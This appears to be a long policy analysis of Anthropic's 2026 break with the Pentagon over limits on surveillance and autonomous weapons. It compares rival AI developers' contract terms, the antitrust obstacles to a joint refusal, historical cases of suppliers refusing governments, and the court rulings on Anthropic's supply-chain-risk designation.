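Anthropic's two limits would have applied even to lawful uses. The dispute over surveillance centered on data that the government can buy, such as phone locations and web-browsing records. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid collecting such data about Americans in bulk, and the Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). In a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The memo gives only Anthropic's side, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

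OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract mostly sets these limits by referring to existing law and policy. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The first version of the contract also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but this did not cover much of the data that brokers sell. In Fortune (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, raised the same concern as Amodei about such data.

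After protests from employees and users, Altman asked Michael to rework the deal. The amendment of 2 March forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with commercially acquired personal information. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, so OpenAI had no contract to replace Mythos at those agencies in May. In a memo to staff reported by Fortune (2026), Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

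The Pentagon agreed to a clause about purchased data with OpenAI within days of breaking with Anthropic over the same issue. To explain the difference, an official told Axios that Anthropic had not wanted a reasonable discussion because of "personal vendettas" (*OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026). The Pentagon's weaker bargaining position probably mattered too, because it had just ordered the removal of its only working classified model and had strong reason not to lose the replacement the same week.

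In Google's contract, both sides agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and should not be used for either "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to PYMNTS. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, 9to5Google reported.

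| | Terms Anthropic sought | OpenAI, as amended | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Any use except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including with purchased data | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Should not be used for it without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
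| Safety filters | No power to block requests on closed networks | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google adjusts them on request |

xAI has not published its terms.

### Who decides what is lawful

Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon initially decides whether a use is lawful. Anthropic wanted to ban mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons even where they were lawful, so the parties could only have argued about whether a particular use fell into one of those categories.

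Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the key difference between the two approaches is that Anthropic wanted a prohibition it could enforce, while OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets. A former CIA lawyer is more critical in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, arguing that courts have ruled on so few national-security questions that almost any use of AI is at least arguably lawful, and that an arguably lawful use does not breach OpenAI's contract. The lawyer concludes that OpenAI's paragraph on autonomous weapons "effectively achieves nothing", because hardly any law forbids such weapons.

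OpenAI disagrees, arguing that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. Tillipman replies that nobody can judge this without the contract's full text. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract's reference to those laws and policies limits the Pentagon only where they already forbade something.

Jake Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, takes a middle position in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026). He calls the exclusion of the intelligence agencies meaningful because of their history of bulk data collection, but he doubts the protection offered by the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million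 users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans without setting out to track any of them. The government has also long held that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has.

The two approaches would differ in the case of the prayer app. An analyst who asked a model to find patterns in the whole data set could say that the Americans in it were incidental, and OpenAI's clause might allow that. Anthropic's phrase about analysing bulk data would have covered the request whatever the analyst intended. The Pentagon's lawyers could also argue that the purchase was legal. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency told congressional staff that, in its view, buying location data needs no warrant, even though the Supreme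 Court requires one to get such data from a phone company.

The difference would matter less during an operation. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on closed networks, so under Anthropic's contract too, the Pentagon would have acted on its own reading of the terms and argued later. Tillipman points out that a supplier under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working during a dispute and claim money afterwards. The AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the main procurement rules, under which a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. A company could respond to a breach by ending the contract, but only after the breach had happened.

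A filter that checks how the model is being used can act sooner. OpenAI describes a "cloud-only" deployment in which it runs and updates such filters, known as classifiers. It argues that cloud-only deployment also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the weapon itself. That is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon with a working link.

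If the description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more power to interrupt its work than Anthropic had. Claude Gov's monitor could only record a risk score. The Pentagon had complained that a vendor might stop a model in mid-mission, and a classifier that blocks requests could do that. Tillipman asks which term prevails when OpenAI's filter blocks something lawful. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests how the Pentagon would answer. Altman seemed aware of the problem when he told his staff that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

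### Why a lone refusal mostly moves sales

Suppose two equally good developers can supply an army whose contract is worth 10 units of profit (the numbers here are invented). Each developer either sells without limits or insists on them. If both take the same position, they share the contract. If only one insists on limits, the army buys everything from the other. If both insist, the army has no other supplier and accepts the limits, which each developer values at 3 units on top of its profit.

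| | B sells without limits | B insists on limits |
|---|---|---|
| A sells without limits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 10, B gets 0 |
| A insists on limits | A gets 0, B gets 10 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

A earns more by selling without limits, whatever B does. If B sells without limits, A gets 5 by doing the same and 0 by insisting on limits. If B insists on limits, A gets 10 by selling without them and 8 by insisting too. The same is true for B, so both sell without limits and get 5 each, although they would have had 8 each if both had insisted on limits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

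The result depends on how much the firms value the limits. If each valued them at 6, insisting together would give each firm 11, and neither could gain by giving them up to earn 10. Each firm would then insist as long as it trusted the other to do so. In general, the limits have to be worth more than half the contract. That threshold is low for a company like Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract was worth at most about 1.4% of a year's revenue. The supply-chain-risk label made refusing far more expensive, because it threatened the company's business with every defence contractor.

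The table also assumes that the army gives in when both firms insist on the limits. If it goes without instead, both firms get nothing. If the firms value the limits at 3, insisting together is better than selling together only when the chance that the army gives in is above 62.5% (5 divided by 8).

In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted similar limits, and xAI had already sold the Pentagon access to Grok. If the other developers had all refused, the Pentagon would have had only Grok, and it was unclear whether Grok could do all of Claude's work. That might have been enough to make the Pentagon resume negotiations. OpenAI took the milder step of asking the government, as part of its deal, to offer every developer, including Anthropic, the same terms. With common terms, no developer could gain an advantage by accepting looser limits than a rival, but OpenAI's terms included "all lawful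 purposes", which Anthropic had already refused.

### What stands in the way of refusing together

US antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors not to sell to a customer. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people at public expense in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. The city gave in within about two weeks, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers' joint refusal had been illegal.

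AI developers would be asking for limits on use, not for money, and could say they were acting for public safety, but that might not protect them from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1982 the court did protect a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, but the boycotters were customers, not rival sellers.

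Even limited contact between rivals can lead to a legal claim. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of the case concerns the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers say that a slower industry gives them less for their money.

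The suit has nothing to do with the military, and anyone can file one. But the plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself, and the same distinction between acting alone and acting jointly would apply to refusing the Pentagon. A developer that refuses alone takes little antitrust risk, but the risk is a good deal higher if it first asks its rivals whether they will refuse too.

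Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for AI companies, and senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The executive branch was hostile to the idea. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to gain protection from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

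Some lawyers think the companies need no antitrust exemption for ordinary safety work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more safety coordination than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government could provide the protection instead.

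All these proposals concern cooperation on safety, which a government might want. A joint refusal to supply the Pentagon is much less likely to get legal protection, because the federal government would have to legalise a boycott of its own military. A state that tried to protect such a boycott would probably end up in court against the federal government.

The government can also make developers lose more business by refusing if it puts the same clause in every contract. Hegseth's memo did this for the Pentagon. By March the General Services Administration had drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies, which would also stop an AI system from refusing a request because of its developer's own policies. A developer that refused the clause would then lose the whole federal market. In the example, if the work at stake grows from 10 units to 20, each firm has to value the limits at more than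 10, instead of more than 5, for a joint refusal to hold.

Every new supplier makes a joint refusal harder to sustain. If each of three developers has an 80% chance of continuing to refuse, and they decide independently, there is a 51% chance that all three do. With eight developers, the chance is 17%. The Pentagon's list of 1 May includes Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia that has few other customers who might object. Nvidia has also given up the power to refuse use of its own open-weight models. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all refused, the Pentagon could still use open-weight models. The best American one was about six months behind in December, so a joint refusal could set the Pentagon back by months but could not leave it without AI.

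### Did a less careful supplier take over?

Critics of refusal argue that when a careful developer leaves, a less careful one takes its place and the public ends up with weaker safeguards. Altman made a similar prediction to his staff, saying that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

Google agreed to adjust its filters on request and gave up "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". xAI accepted "all lawful use" without announcing any limits. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that xAI was also the only frontier developer to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited bid involving OpenAI to translate voice commands.

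The news site The Intercept sued the government and obtained over 400 pages of contract papers. OpenAI's version of 27 February has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out entirely. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI. But The Intercept was still waiting for those two companies' classified-network agreements, where such a section would most likely be.

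Under the July 2025 contracts, all four developers were to brief the Pentagon on the risks of coming models, comment on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. Besides losing sales, a developer that leaves gives up these chances to warn the military about its own technology. A less worried company may use the same chances differently.

Another document described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national-security work. A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft and that OpenAI had rejected it and kept it out of the final agreement. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself confirmed the Pentagon's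 request.

This document supports the backfire argument less than it appears to. The related paperwork is dated 6 February, three weeks before the break, so the Pentagon wanted more compliant models while it still had Claude. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier also turned down one of the Pentagon's terms and kept the contract. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, too, left a $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

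The argument's main problem is that Anthropic could not have stayed on its old terms. The Pentagon had said it would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use. If Anthropic had agreed, it would have given up the two limits itself. The fair comparison is between ChatGPT or Gemini under "all lawful purposes" and Claude under the same rule.

The refusal did not bring in xAI either, because xAI had already signed. The Pentagon wanted several suppliers in any case. An officer with several models can give Grok a request that Claude would decline, whether or not Claude is still on the network. A careful supplier that stays can make its own model safer, but it has little effect on what the other suppliers will do.

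Anthropic's refusal may have improved some terms. OpenAI added its clause on purchased data because people compared its contract with the one Anthropic had turned down. In May, the White House was reportedly ready to give Anthropic an NSA contract without the phrase "any lawful use". Neither development shows that the limits work in practice, and the Pentagon could interpret OpenAI's clause narrowly. But a company that had quietly accepted the Pentagon's wording in February would have had no reason to expect such a clause or contract.

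The Pentagon may have lost care in ordinary work, such as choosing targets with human approval or summarising intelligence. Anthropic could supply only limited care from outside. When asked whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know. Most of the remaining care would have to come from the model's own behaviour. Claude does much worse than Gemini on at least one measure of that behaviour, how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, although Google signed the most permissive terms that have become public.

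## What happened after earlier refusals by technology suppliers

Employee protests led Google to leave a Pentagon AI project in 2018, though it later signed the most permissive of the 2026 contracts. Since 2018, other companies have stopped selling face recognition to American police and cloud services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Drug makers have also kept their products from being used in American executions. Governments found substitutes in all four cases, but only the drug makers prevented some of them from acting for years, by leaving them without drugs for executions.

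### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017. The Pentagon wanted software to label people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because its drones recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google joined that September. It told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked messages showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019).

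Most of Google's staff learned of the contract from the press in March 2018. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, Firstpost reported. On 1 June, Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

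The Pentagon therefore had nine months' notice, and Google kept working in the meantime. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The Maven team then kept using the algorithms, and another company maintained them. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that the new company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved it.

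Apple ended that arrangement in early 2020, when it bought the company that maintained the algorithms and stopped its Maven work. The company was presumably Xnor.ai, a start-up that Apple bought and then pulled out of Maven, according to The Information. By then, Google's algorithms had remained in use for most of a year after Google's contract ended.

Larger companies had also joined. Microsoft earned $30 million from related work begun in 2019, and Amazon earned $20 million from work begun in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021) used public spending records to show that both were subcontractors, along with Palantir and several start-ups. The three main contracts, all held by ECS Federal, paid out about $449 million, according to *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased* (Poulson, 2024). The largest has a contract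 number from the 2018 fiscal year, before Google left, so the Pentagon was already spreading the work among several companies.

Google had supplied Maven with the image recognition that produced detections. Palantir's main product, which it began building in 2018, was a platform to display Maven's data and detections, and it became the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Palantir as the company that stepped in after Google, but Palantir would probably have won that work even if Google had stayed.

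It is hard to tell what the Pentagon lost when Google left Maven. After a US drone killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team blamed Google, writing that the civilians would have lived if nobody had delayed the project. The strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, and Maven had spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest. More than half of its early detections were wrong. Google's withdrawal could plausibly have delayed Maven, but nobody has shown that a more mature version would have been running on that drone or would have changed the decision to fire.

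Robert Work, who had approved Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, worried that Google's exit from it would "start a stampede" of other companies, MeriTalk reported. No stampede followed, at least among the large cloud companies. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, saw some benefit in the timing because the dispute had not come on the verge of a war (quoted in FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*). Tech Inquiry, a watchdog run by a researcher who had quit Google in protest over another project, concluded that officials had "dramatically overreacted". By December 2022 Google was sharing a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*).

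The protest's clearest effect was on Google itself. Days after announcing its exit, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. The pledge lasted six years and eight months, until Google replaced it in February 2025 with broader principles that do not mention weapons. Google argued in *Responsible AI* that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security.

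Google's employees protested again in 2026. Close to 600 signed a letter against the classified contract when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May, but Google went ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quotes a former employee who resigned over Maven. She said layoffs had weakened the staff, and Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists where people had organised in 2018. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the same terms, so its refusal would have deprived the Pentagon of less than in 2018.

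### Face recognition for police

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face-recognition software. Two days later Amazon barred police for one year from using the face recognition in its Rekognition service, and in May 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. On 11 June 2020 Microsoft said that it had not been selling face recognition to American police departments and promised not to do so until a national law regulated the technology.

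Few police forces had to change anything, because most that used face recognition bought it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, which kept selling it. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, did stop using Rekognition.

Clearview AI grew fastest. It said that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had used its service by January 2020 and more than 3,100 by late 2021, counting agencies that had only tried it. This growth came after the withdrawals, but they probably contributed little to it, because Clearview sold a different service. Police using Amazon's Rekognition had to supply their own photographs, such as mugshots, to compare a face with. Clearview had copied billions of pictures from websites and social media, so officers could search for people the police had never arrested. Amazon's customers could not do that even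 before the June 2020 withdrawals.

Several cities banned their police from using face recognition at around the same time. San Francisco did so in May 2019, Boston on 24 June 2020, less than two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and Portland, Oregon, in September 2020. The protests after Floyd's death and research showing that many systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces put pressure on both companies and councils. The withdrawals may have helped councillors in Boston and Portland argue that the technology was not ready, but San Francisco passed its ban a year before the companies withdrew.

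A city's ban can restrict its police much more than one company's refusal can, because it applies whoever the supplier is. But The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, and Virginia replaced a near-ban with rules that let police use the technology. Clearview also lost customers when it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy act in 2022. It agreed not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, or to police in Illinois for five years.

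The companies' promises still allowed many government uses of face recognition. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about $70 million for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching. Amazon's ban covered police but not armies. In early 2024 the Israeli army uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for face recognition of Palestinians, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*.

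### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) hired a law firm to investigate, noting that its standard terms forbade such use. On 25 September Microsoft switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

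A supplier with complete power to switch off a service may still not know when to use it. Microsoft had to learn from The Guardian what the computers it ran might contain. The company promises not to look at its customers' data, and it kept that promise during its review, so its investigators searched its own accounts, emails and documents. They found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's story, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that the company could not obtain (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

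The cut-off came 50 days after the first report, and the recordings had apparently gone by then. Unit 8200 seems to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the story, according to passages from The Guardian republished by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The newspaper put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second could move that much in about a week:

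8 × 10^15 bytes / (1.25 × 10^10 bytes per second) = 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days

The timing is therefore believable. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions, and no published evidence confirms that the recordings reached Amazon. The photographs in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* show only that the army was already using Amazon when it left Microsoft. That would have made a move easier, because the army would not have had to find and approve a new supplier.

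An anonymous Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the cut-off had not harmed the military's operations. That may well be true, although Israel had reason to say so either way. The unit owned the recordings and only needed somewhere to store them, which any large cloud company could provide. Replacing the AI services may have taken more work, because programmers would have had to connect their tools to different services.

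Amnesty International noted that Microsoft continued to sell the ministry other products, including some for security and military purposes. *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after its review, the company announced stricter human-rights checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide and new ways for employees to report concerns. The refusal thus changed Microsoft's rules more than it changed what Unit 8200 could do. Those rules could later affect other customers if Microsoft keeps them longer than Google kept its pledge.

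### Drugs for lethal injection

Until 2010, most American states that executed prisoners injected the same three drugs. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, a second drug caused paralysis, and potassium chloride stopped the heart. Only one American company, Hospira, made thiopental. After production problems, it planned to make the drug at a factory in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making thiopental.

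Many states switched to pentobarbital, a similar drug. Its Danish maker, Lundbeck, responded in July 2011 by making buyers sign a promise not to resell it to prisons. In December the European Union added both drugs to the goods that need an export licence, which officials must refuse if the drug is likely to be used in an execution. By May 2016, when Pfizer restricted its own products, more than 20 American and European manufacturers had set up similar controls, and prisons could no longer buy execution drugs on the open market.

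The states found three ways around this. Some paid compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, to make pentobarbital. These pharmacies feared protests, so legislatures passed laws to keep their names secret. Other states tried different drugs, such as the sedative midazolam. In July 2014, Arizona took nearly two hours to kill Joseph Wood with 15 doses of midazolam and a painkiller. The Supreme Court still allowed executions with midazolam the following year.

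Alabama stopped using drugs to execute some prisoners. In January 2024 it became the first state to execute someone with nitrogen, which replaces the oxygen the prisoner breathes. Louisiana also executed someone with nitrogen in 2025. Three large gas companies have refused to sell nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up 78% of the air and many other firms sell it.

The table gives the number of executions in each year, as counted by the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group.

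| Period | Executions in each year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---:|
| 2006–2010 | 53, 42, 37, 52, 46 | 46 |
| 2011–2015 | 43, 43, 39, 35, 28 | 38 |
| 2016–2020 | 20, 23, 25, 22, 17 | 21 |
| 2021–2025 | 11, 18, 24, 25, 47 | 25 |

Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but they had also fallen by more than half over the previous 11 years, from 98 in 1999. Juries were imposing fewer death sentences, and courts were blocking more executions. Texas always managed to get drugs, but its executions still fell by 59%, from 17 in 2010 to 7 in 2016. In the rest of the country, where many states had trouble finding drugs, they fell by 55%, from 29 to 13. The national figures therefore do not show that the refusals caused the decline.

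The evidence from individual states is much stronger. South Carolina's drugs expired in 2013 and it could not buy more. It executed nobody from May 2011 until September 2024. By then, the legislature had promised to keep suppliers' names secret. Ohio executed eight people in 2010 but has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, explained in 2019 that if the state used a company's drugs to kill prisoners, the company might stop selling it medicines for other people in the state's care.

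Missouri had faced a similar threat in 2013, when it planned to execute Allen Nicklasson with propofol. American hospitals used propofol in millions of operations and got most of it from a German company, Fresenius Kabi. Doctors warned that the EU might restrict exports and cause a shortage. The governor called off the execution in October, which protected the supply, and propofol has never become an execution drug. But Missouri found a pharmacy willing to make pentobarbital and executed Nicklasson in December, seven weeks later than planned.

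In 2025 the number of executions in the United States rose to 47, the most since 2009. Florida carried out 19 of them, all by injection. The manufacturers still opposed the use of their drugs in executions, but Florida had kept its drugs secret and its governor was signing death warrants at a record rate. The restrictions had worked best in states whose leaders did not especially want to get around them.

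### When a refusal takes something away

| | Who filled the gap | How long it took | What the government could no longer do | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven | A start-up, then Microsoft, Amazon and others | Google left after nine months' notice, with no known gap | Little, apart from a possible delay | A weapons pledge, until February 2025 |
| Face recognition | Specialists already selling to police | No gap for most forces | Use Rekognition | Amazon's open-ended ban, and city bans with other causes |
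| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Reportedly Amazon | Days for the recordings | Use certain Azure services | Stricter checks on security contracts |
| Execution drugs | Secret pharmacies, other drugs, nitrogen | From weeks to 13 years | In some states, carry out executions | Manufacturers' and EU controls |

The drug makers' refusal had more effect, partly because nearly all of them took part and because they controlled what their distributors did. When Google left Project Maven, Microsoft and Amazon willingly took on the work. Three face-recognition companies also refused to supply the police, but the police mostly used other companies' products.

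The drug makers also had repeated chances to refuse. Prisons use up some of the drugs and the rest expire, so a state has to find a willing seller again every year or two. Maven's software, by contrast, kept running after its supplier left, as an installed AI model would.

The export controls turned a company's choice into a legal duty. Google could drop its weapons pledge on its own, but a European manufacturer that decided to supply drugs for executions would still need a licence. The drug companies also had power that no technology supplier had in the other three cases, because hospitals needed their medicines. A software company could try something similar by threatening to withdraw its office programs from a ministry that misused its AI. None of the technology companies in these cases made such a threat, which would have been a far more serious step than dropping one contract.

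Even a refusal this broad failed wherever a determined state could find one small supplier. Texas uses five grams of pentobarbital for an execution, so one pharmacy could meet a state's yearly needs with a small batch. A refusal to supply software has the same weakness, because a single willing developer can copy its model for an entire army.

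## What lasted from the public dispute of 2026

The Pentagon still had AI after Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal started a public dispute that drew in the staff of rival companies, two federal courts and Congress. In the earlier cases, some of the strongest effects came where governments wrote limits into law, as the European Union did with execution drugs. In early December 2026, Congress was still working on the defence bill that contained much of its response, and the two courts had disagreed about whether the Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic.

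### Employees and users

More than 875 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. Only the joint refusal they sought could have left the Pentagon short of good suppliers. The letter carried less antitrust risk than talks between the companies would have, because employees who state their opinions publicly are not making an agreement on their employers' behalf.

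OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway. Protests by its staff and users then pushed Altman to reopen the contract, and he obtained the clause on purchased data. Google signed about two months later on looser terms, despite another letter from its own employees. Google's staff did end a military contract in 2018, when more than 4,600 of them signed a petition. That was over five times as many people as signed the joint letter of 2026.

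OpenAI was also more vulnerable to pressure from its users than Google was. ChatGPT users could protest by switching to Claude the same day. They could return just as easily, so this pressure probably works best in the first days of a dispute. Google is harder to pressure this way because Gemini is built into its search engine, email and phones.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

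Congress wrote the older law in 2010, out of concern that a globalised computer industry left the military open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. Pentagon instructions from 2012 attributed the danger to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic challenged this designation before Judge Lin in San Francisco, along with the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors.

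The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage and manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. Companies challenge its use directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 26 March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic unlawfully, and she suspended the measures challenged in her court. In her final ruling on 27 August, she decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favor.

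The most important claim concerned free speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that its speech was protected and was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, but Lin found that it had not proved this. After its lawyers dropped the claim that Anthropic could access running models, their only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was "trust", which they said the company had lost partly through its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

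Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". At the meeting three days earlier, he had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, without suggesting that the model was unsafe.

Lin also considered the Pickering test, which courts use when the government disciplines its own employees or contractors for what they say. The test gives the government more leeway because courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its operations. She held that the test did not apply to Anthropic's case and that the company would have won under it anyway.

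Anthropic's other successful claims were about procedure and the limits of Hegseth's authority. The Fifth Amendment entitled the company to a chance to respond before the government penalised it. The 2010 law required Hegseth to decide in writing that no milder measure was reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. All the government's reasoning was in a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that the Pentagon had made procedural errors. Hegseth had also exceeded his authority under the law by forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

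Lin rejected one constitutional claim, about the separation of powers, and some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. Anthropic won nearly everything else, but the ruling could not keep Claude in Maven, because Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using it and Anthropic had not disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

The case affected civilian agencies more. Within a week of the president's post, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models, the National Nuclear Security Administration had issued stop-work orders, and State Department staff had been told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". At the General Services Administration, the president's ban was meant to be permanent but lasted five weeks.

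### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law, two to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined him, and Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude in its information systems, by the department or its contractors, was a security risk covered by the law. Reuters reported that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

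The wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement. Under the 2010 law, Lin could ask whether Anthropic was an adversary, which it plainly was not. The 2018 law required the Pentagon to show only that the company's product created a risk, not that the company was hostile.

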